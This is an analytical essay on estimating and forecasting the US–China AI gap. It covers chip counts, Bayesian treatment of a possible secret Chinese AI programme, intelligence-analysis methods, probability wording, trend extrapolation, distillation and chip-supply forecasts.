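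Even a perfect transcript would prove only what Liang said, and Liang was addressing potential investors, which was a reason to make DeepSeek's hardware sound adequate. The comparison between the two kinds of chip still holds up fairly well. At about 2.5 H100e each, 4,000 Nvidia B200s come to 10,000 H100e. Sixteen thousand Huawei Ascend chips come to about 12,000 H100e if they are 910Cs and 8,000 if they are 950DTs. Cunningham also finds that three to five Ascend chips match one Nvidia GB300 for serving users, where memory speed matters most. For training, the ratio is eight or ten to one, so 16,000 Ascend chips would replace only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

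The transcript led to speculation that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's chips. Huawei had said in April that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had been used for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify which stage. Cunningham estimates that demand for DeepSeek's paid services is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion if most requests went to the smaller V4 Flash. Those chips could therefore plausibly handle that demand and much of the post-training.

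On Cunningham's figures, a pre-training run the size of Kimi K3's would take 16,000 Ascend 950DTs about five months, with no capacity left for users. The 950DT wasn't due until late 2026, months after V4 came out, so DeepSeek can't have pre-trained V4 on it. DeepSeek could have used older Ascend chips, but its earlier attempt to train R2 on them failed, and Cunningham thinks the company still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

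## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

The DeepSeek transcript, the images of Horinger and the chip counts are all evidence of what Chinese labs might be doing in private, but none is conclusive. An analyst has to combine them, and can easily dwell on one vivid detail, count a source twice or forget how unlikely the claim was to begin with. Six steps reduce these errors.

1. List the rival hypotheses, including the dull ones. A lab that releases nothing for six months may be hiding a strong model, but it may also lack chips or have had a training run fail.
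2. Ask how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. Silence is likely under all three of these, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.
3. Remove pieces that share a source. Chip.pl's *Chiny trzymały tę informację w tajemnicy* (2026) looks like Polish confirmation that China has 6,000 times the computing power that rankings show, until the last line credits the South China Morning Post.
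4. Update. Start with the odds before the evidence, called the prior, and multiply them by the ratio of the two likelihoods from step 2, once for each independent piece. This is Bayes' theorem.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable inputs and report the range.
6. Name the evidence that would change the judgement.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The first two steps resemble analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). After dropping evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favors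 the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

That scoring rule can give strange results, as *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) illustrates. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. ACH ranks the second higher, although four pieces strongly support the first. The method also does not use prior probabilities. According to *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), it therefore departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as they do with secret programmes.

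Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. Each analyst estimated the chances that a fictional detainee belonged to each of four tribes, given the tribes' sizes and how common 12 traits were in each. The analysts who used ACH were wrong by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, while random guesses would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that ACH helped. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

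ACH users were much better at judging which traits were informative (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct answer, against 0.17 for non-users), but they didn't turn this into better probabilities. It therefore seems sensible to keep ACH's table and replace its scoring with Bayes' theorem. The experiment may also undervalue ACH, because it supplied all the hypotheses and likelihoods, and in real work thinking of the hypotheses can be the hard part. Karvetski and Mandel used evidence of varying reliability in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, and ACH again gave no advantage.

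Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging improved random guesses by a similar amount, so much of that gain came from extreme answers cancelling out. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which averaging random guesses couldn't do. Averaging just three people's estimates gave most of the reduction in error, so even a small team benefits from averaging estimates that its members wrote down separately before talking.

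### A worked example: a secret programme

Suppose the question is whether the Chinese state is running a large secret AI programme. All the inputs here are illustrative. Before searching, the analyst gives the programme a 10% chance of existing, and thinks one that large would leave visible signs 70% of the time. The search finds none. If there is no programme, finding nothing is certain (leaving false alarms aside), so the new probability is

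(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 3%.

Suppose the analyst instead has three indicators, such as satellite images, electricity records and job advertisements, and each would reveal a real programme half the time. If they are independent, a real programme goes undetected by all three only 12.5% of the time, and finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to about 1.4%. If all three depend on one source, such as a single satellite survey that three research groups reused, a real programme goes undetected half the time, and the probability is about 5%. An analyst who wrongly treats these indicators as independent understates the probability almost fourfold.

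Indicators can also fail together without sharing a source. For example, an underground data centre with its own generator is hidden from satellites and absent from the grid's records.

False alarms matter when a search does find something. If suspicious signs would turn up 20% of the time even without a programme, one such sign raises the 10% only to

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 28%.

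Many reported signs are weak evidence. The blog post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by bedwards, cites a military complex of about 1,500 acres with heavy security and underground construction. An ordinary command centre would have all of these too, so they barely change the odds that the complex hides an AGI program. Cooling equipment far beyond what the complex's offices need would be much better evidence.

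The result depends on the prior as well as on the search:

| Prior | Signs visible 40% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 20% | 11% | 4% |

Two analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different priors. Each should state their prior so that readers can see where the disagreement comes from.

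### How visible would it be?

Published work gives some basis for the 70% figure but doesn't measure it directly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that data centres are mostly detectable once they hold about 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 MW. Sites of that size need large cooling plants, which look odd on a small building. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW threshold comes from one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its owner actively conceals it.

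Electricity use and cooling become less distinctive at about the same site size, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. At Horinger's efficiency, the same computing power from Huawei chips would take about 210 MW, so a secret site would have to be larger than one of China's largest known sites. But Scher and Thiergart also point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could perhaps power such a site without the grid.

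A smaller programme could still matter. At the per-chip speed that DeepSeek's figures imply, 10,000 H100e would repeat V3's final training run in about 12 days. The hypothesis therefore has to include a size, because the 70% might be reasonable for 100,000 H100e and far too high for 5,000.

A lack of signs is evidence only if somebody has looked for them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers about 15% of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Even in the United States, Epoch AI thinks the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 78% of the chips to an owning company, which narrows the search. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips still have no known owner, and smuggled ones are the hardest to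 trace.

A secret programme could run inside a known company's data centre instead of its own building. Suppose the 10% prior consists of 7% for a programme at a separate site, which would leave visible signs 85% of the time, and 3% for one inside a known site, which would leave them 35% of the time. The overall chance of visible signs is still 70%, and finding none still lowers the probability of a secret programme to about 3%. But about two-thirds of that 3% is now the possibility of a programme inside a known site, so more satellite searches would add little.

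In that case, people are the better source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among six main ways to check compliance with an agreement, and treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, which might reveal hiring or chip rentals. How well these methods work depends partly on how many people know about the programme. If each participant independently had a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance of exposure that year would be 63% with 500 participants and 10% with 50. Chinese labs can be small; Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

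The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with 80% confidence that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute under a future agreement with the United States if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025. The estimate, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, counts only what China could divert without giving the US unambiguous evidence, and it assumes that the US enforces the deal competently. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

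Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) restates this as confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be under inspection, but the original percentage is a share of the world's compute. If China has a tenth of the world's compute, as Epoch AI estimated in October, 1.4% of the world's total is about 14% of China's.

### Who gains from which estimate

Almost everyone who publishes an estimate of China's AI has a stake in how readers take it.

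| Who | Estimate that helps them |
|---|---|
| Chip sellers | China already has enough chips, so sales to it change little |
| Advocates of export controls | Controls hold China back, and it would catch up without them |
| Opponents of export controls | Controls have failed, or have pushed China to make its own chips |
| American AI companies | A close race when they want lighter rules; a lead that rests on chips when they want export controls |
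| Advocates of regulation or a slowdown | A lead long enough to spend some of it on safety |
| Opponents of regulation | A small lead that any delay would lose |
| Chinese labs | Little compute and great efficiency for the public; enough compute for investors |
| Chinese state media | A small gap that is closing fast |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in April that China already had enough computing power to build frontier AI because it makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replied that this category includes the chips in washing machines and car engines, and put China's output of chips that matter for AI at roughly a million. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says compute is likely to decide the AI contest and attributes much of China's weakness in compute to American export controls. A bill from Representative John Moolenaar would allow exports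 of chips up to 110% as powerful as the best that China can make at scale, so a higher official estimate of Huawei's best chip would let Nvidia sell more.

In both the United States and China, opponents of regulation use the capability gap between the two countries as an argument. Baker and colleagues cite a report that American technology lobbyists defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give the American lead to China. They also describe Chinese officials backing away from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

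Chinese labs have reasons to understate their hardware, since smuggled chips are illegal and a lab that seems to achieve a lot with few chips attracts admiration. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* helps correct the impression that DeepSeek had little hardware. It reports that when DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, built its data centres, only four other companies in China had as many AI chips, all of them large technology firms.

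An interested party can still be right, so the analyst adjusts for interest by asking how likely the person would be to make the statement if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a chip seller would say "China has enough chips" 90% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the statement would raise the probability that it is true from 50% to only 53%. If the same seller would admit that China is short of chips 30% of the time when that is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the admission would raise the probability of a shortage from 50% to 86%. Any figures or documents that come with a statement need a separate check, since an audited account is good evidence whoever publishes it.

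China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) contains both claims that flatter China and admissions of weakness. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says that the gap in large models was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and then fell to two to three months. Both figures overstate China's progress compared with other estimates. Epoch AI's largest measured gap was 14 months, and most broad estimates for 2026 are between four and nine months. But the article also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state think tank, on Chinese models' weakness in harder reasoning and tool use, and on chips whose incompatible software slows developers down. These admissions deserve more weight than the headline, although experts who describe a shortage may also want the state to pay for fixing it.

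The same test applies to researchers. Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, has called for an AI safety treaty, and a treaty is easier to argue for if inspectors can find every hidden chip. Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that small sites escape detection is more credible because it goes against that interest.

### Assuming that the other side wants the same thing

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that another country has the same aims and methods as one's own. Because American labs are racing to build AGI, many Americans suppose that Beijing is too. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race". RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly finds that discussion in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and focuses on economic and industrial uses.

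An analyst can overcorrect, however, and assume that China has no interest in AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and everyday uses of AI. Part of the argument relies on the 2017 plan's disputed phrase about "general artificial intelligence", and that part is weak if the translation is wrong. But the two aims are compatible, so spending on factory robots isn't evidence against an AGI programme.

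Mirror-imaging can also mislead an analyst about methods. William Hannas of CSET estimated for The Washington Times (2025) that 30% to 40% of the Chinese state's spending on AGI may go to alternatives, including brain-inspired approaches. He inferred this from the number of funding items in government documents, because nobody knows the exact sums. If his estimate is roughly right, an analyst who looks only for huge clusters may miss some programmes. Suppose 35% of possible secret programmes used such approaches and left visible signs only 20% of the time. The chance of seeing signs would fall from 70% to about 53%, and finding none would leave a 5% probability that a secret programme exists, rather than 3%.

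Chinese writers accuse the West of a different misjudgement. The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals, argue that American AI developers and their backers exaggerate the rivalry to protect their profits. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI* summarises the essay as saying that these interests have pushed for export controls abroad and deregulation at home. The editors cite DeepSeek as proof that progress doesn't require vast capital, and credit socialism with a more humane path. Jeffrey Ding, who published the translation in *ChinAI*, replied that the essay "makes some overly crude comparisons". He has written elsewhere that Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy too.

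The editors are right that some Americans profit from fear of China. But they treat American companies as one bloc, even though Anthropic wants more regulation and supports chip controls that Nvidia opposes. They also attribute DeepSeek's openness to the social system, although commercial motives could explain it just as well. One way to guard against such errors is to explain the other country's behaviour by its own institutions and incentives, then check whether the explanation also predicts what its companies do when their interests conflict.

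### Putting confidence into words

People interpret words of probability very differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65 percent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Official scales now attach numbers to the words, but the American and British scales differ.

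| US intelligence standard | Probability | British yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

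In a threat analysis, Recorded Future (2025) judged China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States in AI by 2030, China's target date. On the American scale, "unlikely" means a 20% to 45% chance, which is much higher than many readers would assume.

An estimate should come with an explanation of how it was derived. CNAS (2025) does this well for chip smuggling. It gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and explains that these figures are extrapolated from known cases, not a count of confirmed ones.

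Likelihood and confidence are separate. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate that there is a 5% chance a secret programme exists. The American standard forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

A bad judgement about the secret programme might read:

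> China may well be pursuing a covert AGI effort, and multiple reports suggest it has massive hidden facilities. We cannot rule out that it is closer to a breakthrough than most people believe.

No event could prove this wrong. It gives no size, date or probability, and the "multiple reports" may all repeat one blog post. With the illustrative inputs used above, a better version would be:

> On public evidence up to 30 November 2026, there is about a 5% chance (range 1% to 20%) that the Chinese state is running an unannounced AI programme with at least 100,000 H100e. The range reflects different views of how likely such a programme was before the search and how likely it would be to leave visible signs. Confidence in this estimate is low, because nobody has tested how often public methods find hidden sites in China. A programme inside known company data centres would be especially hard to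 detect. Unexplained cooling equipment for 100 MW or more, or the disappearance of many senior researchers from public work, would raise the estimate. Outside inspections that found no sign of such a programme at the largest known sites would lower it.

The better version uses a number because no single term would convey the whole judgement. The 5% figure falls on the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and the range extends to the edge of "unlikely".

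## Forecasting whether the gap will widen or close

An estimate of China's position can go out of date within months, so officials who set export controls or consider a slowdown also need a forecast. Analysts have made such forecasts since well before ChatGPT, and enough time has passed to compare the older ones with what happened.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2025

Jeffrey Ding made one of the first careful attempts in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a March 2018 report. Ding scored the two countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and combined the results into an index of 17 for China and 33 for the United States. China led only in access to data. The index had no dates, so nobody can score it exactly, but it described the next few years much better than Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would catch up by 2020. Data was the index's weakest component, because labs in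 both countries trained on much the same web text.

In November 2024 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The State of Chinese AI*, sketched an "extreme bear case". Chinese labs had few large clusters and little appetite for risk, so they would always be about six months behind, catching up with models that American labs had already moved past. Unusually, Gwern added three questions for readers to answer later:

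- After six months, where had the result that everyone was rushing to imitate come from? The answer was China, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.
- After 12 months, was the best AI data centre in China? It was in the United States.
- After 18 months, were people using a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it was undeniably better? On the broad indices, American models still led.

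Gwern therefore got two out of three, and the six-month lag was close to what Epoch AI later measured.

R1 surprised investors more than it should have. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history, according to 80,000 Hours. But anyone reading DeepSeek's papers had some warning, because the company had published V3 and its training figures a month earlier. R1 came about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, which matches the shortest lag that Epoch AI has recorded.

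Extrapolating from R1 was the worse mistake. In February 2025, R1 "briefly matched the top US model", according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index (quoted in Wilkins, *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*). OpenAI released o3 that April, and no Chinese model matched it on Epoch AI's index for more than nine months.

Other forecasts estimated the lead in months or years, or predicted whether it would grow or shrink. They include a *Foreign Affairs* article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding, which argued that China's AI prowess was an illusion; the *AI 2027* scenario; RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which ChinaTalk also published as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*; and a forecast by Recorded Future.

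| Date | Forecaster | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Chinese language models trail by years, not months | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | The US is two to three years ahead | The gap never exceeded 14 months on Epoch AI's index |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The best Chinese lab will be about six months behind in mid-2026 | 7.1 months on 15 July 2026, and 4.4 the next day |
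| May 2025 | RAND | Chinese models will match American ones, but the US will keep its lead in total compute | The first part had not happened by late 2026; the second had |
| 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese models lag by three to six months and may lead at times | Epoch AI's average was seven months, and its minimum four |

Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, criticised *AI 2027* for predicting a gap of one to three months in 2026, but a commenter, StanislavKrym, checked the text and found "six". A two-month gap appears later in the scenario, after China steals an American model. The commenter also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that level on 23 April, so the lag on release day was exactly six months. By 30 November it had grown to 7.3 months, which answers the legislator's question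 if no better Chinese model came out in between.

The better forecasts relied on evidence about what labs could actually use, such as large clusters, and on how long Chinese labs had taken to match earlier models. The worse ones relied on official plans or a single impressive release, or underestimated how quickly a follower can copy. Always predicting a gap of about seven months would have been more accurate than most of them. That is partly hindsight, since the average comes from the same years, but it is still a useful baseline for more elaborate forecasts.

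### Extending the trend

One way to forecast the gap is to fit a line to each side's past results and extend it. Mozilla took the first step in September 2026, fitting lines to the length of task that models complete half the time. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months and the closed models' every 5.5 months.

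If 4.4 months is the backward-looking gap, open models are 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings behind. Each month they gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings, so they draw level after

0.8 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 11 months,

or around August 2027. But scaling01's lines on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lead to the opposite conclusion. China's line rises more slowly than America's, so extending both makes the gap grow indefinitely.

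The two results conflict partly because Mozilla compared open models with closed ones on one kind of work, while scaling01 compared countries on a broad index. Each trend line also depends on a few record-setting models, so one release can noticeably change its slope. More seriously, the lines cover years in which Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips abroad and collect the outputs of American models fairly easily. Extending the lines assumes that the labs will still be able to do both.

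### Modelling the causes

The alternative is to estimate what produces the gap and forecast each cause separately. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that sixteen times as much compute should give American labs a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, then sixteenfold is four doublings, and each is worth

13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months.

An analyst can use this rate to estimate the effect of the latest American rules. IFP estimates that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both sources would leave Chinese labs with about 55% of their compute. This loss of 0.86 doublings would set them back about three months. The effect would be smaller at first because smuggled chips already in China will keep running.

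This method most often fails when converting compute into months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that America has five times China's compute and forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind. At IFP's rate, a fivefold advantage would equal a lead of 7.5 months. Neither group can run an experiment to show which rate is right.

The effect of efficiency on the gap is also uncertain. DeepSeek has shown that a lab can do a lot with few chips, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes efficiency as the main hope of labs without much compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect poorer labs to find efficiency gains faster than richer ones, which can run more experiments. American labs can also adopt whatever Chinese labs publish.

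Talent's effect on the gap is harder to estimate in months. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference. But Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top researchers in the United States, and that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as US labs. Capital also affects the gap. Chan, who testified before the House committee on China in April 2026, named limited capital and export controls as reasons Chinese start-ups lack compute.

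The hardest cause to model is AI that helps with AI research. If it doubled the American pace from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, the difference in ability would double from seven points to 14 even if the lag stayed at six months. Chinese labs would get similar help once their own models reached that level, but American models would have advanced further by then.

### Home-grown and derived capability

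Some of these causes depend on the United States and others don't. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count domestic chips, talent and data as home-grown. Their US-derived category covers anything Chinese labs get from smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, the use of American models at work, and distillation.

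According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House stated in July that Moonshot had used both distilled data and banned American chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3. Even if that is entirely true, Moonshot's engineers still had to design the model and make the training run work.

Distillation is the most disputed of the derived sources. American labs now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This is expensive, and a lab that distills the resulting model, by training on its answers, avoids much of the cost. In one experiment, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

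The public evidence that Chinese labs distil American models comes mostly from American companies and agencies. Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, with MiniMax responsible for about 13 million. In September, it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba. Because one company accounted for most of the total in each report, an average per lab would be misleading.

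That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory is good evidence that the campaigns happened, but the agencies infer the campaigns' importance from their scale and sophistication, without comparing a model trained with the distilled data to one trained without it.

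The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek reused the V3 name for later versions, which may explain part of the error. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out, and had switched it off for some of that time, so the data could have contributed only to the last stages of training.

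Better support comes from China. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil leading models, including without their owners' consent. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models, which suggests that some people there were tempted to do it. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake.

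CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who called the accusation unfounded and credited China's self-reliance. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs also dispute that distillation explains their progress. A lab could admit that it distils and still dispute this without contradicting itself.

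### How much is distillation worth?

IFP estimates that distillation narrows the gap by about 6.5 months, a figure calibrated partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. If the gap is now three to six months, that increase would be similar to or smaller than IFP's estimate. ChinaTalk thinks that all the benefits of following, including cheaper data and known research results, total somewhat more than 6.5 months.

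Others think the figure is much lower. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from a frontier model gives a lab a fast start on reasoning, but denies that it drives most Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February very mixed. Much distillation is routine work, such as using a model to clean up existing data, and labs may use American models in undetected ways. A fair range for distillation's contribution is therefore about one month to seven or more.

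The American labs' new defences could narrow that range. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. If distillation is worth six months, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall noticeably further behind. But distillers can work around the defences. Resellers offer access through foreign accounts, and a coding agent's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese labs can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it.

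The United States also tightened its chip rules within months of these defences, so we won't be able to tell from a wider gap alone which measure caused it. Comparing ByteDance with the other labs could partly separate the two effects. If ByteDance obeys its founder's ban, the defences against distillation should hardly affect it, but the limits on renting chips should. Suppose ByteDance's models fall two months further behind over the next year, and those of the labs named in the advisory fall five months further behind. The extra three months would be a very rough estimate of the effect of distillation, since ByteDance also has far more money and a larger stock of chips than most of the others.

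### What if American companies slowed down?

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that for a decision about pacing, the present gap matters less than the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress would slow with them.

Suppose the United States leads by seven ECI points, which is six months of progress at the usual 14 points a year, and American labs then slow to half that pace, gaining only seven points over the next year.

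| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese gain in the year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 0 points |
| Half | 10.5 points | 3.5 points |
| All | 7 points | 7 points |

Amodei's warning about slowing down by more than the American lead corresponds to the top row. The lead should be measured in points here, because a month of progress adds fewer points when the leader is moving slowly.

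None of the published estimates gives the share in the left-hand column. IFP's 6.5 months is an estimate of how much further behind Chinese labs would be without distillation, not how fast they would advance if American labs stopped producing new models to copy. The share would also change during a slowdown. At first, Chinese labs could learn from about six months of American models that they hadn't yet matched. Later they would have to rely more on their own research.

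ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. At 3.3 months per doubling, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months. Holding finished models back longer would shrink the lead less, or not at all, because Chinese labs would have to wait for them too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China. That is plausible for a slowdown of a few months but much less certain for one lasting years, since nobody knows how well Chinese labs would do without a leader to follow.

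### Forecasts of China's chip supply

Analysts can forecast chip production further ahead, because companies publish their plans and factories take years to build. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. After that, Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

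The sources of the gap change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Chinese factories have narrowed the memory gap to 11-fold, but better chips have raised Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to ninefold, which leaves a total gap of about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

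Huawei's plan for the next decade is to stack layers of processor on top of each other. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a far more advanced factory process. Epoch AI explains why this is easier for phones than for AI chips. If 70% of phone processors measuring 137 mm² work, the same rate of defects would leave

0.70^(800/137) ≈ 12%

of 800 mm² dies working. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only 1% or so of the large ones. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors two years earlier.

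McGuire reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected it to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. On deliberately generous assumptions, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both forecasts use the companies' own roadmaps, so their agreement on chip performance is not independent confirmation.

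McGuire's assumptions can already be checked. The generous case put Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, twice what McGuire took to be the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI's estimate is now the same. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, midway between McGuire's median and generous cases. McGuire's conclusion still holds because the gap is so large. McGuire also thought China's refusal to import a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. A year later China was still in effect blocking even the H200, so a real preference for domestic chips now looks more likely.

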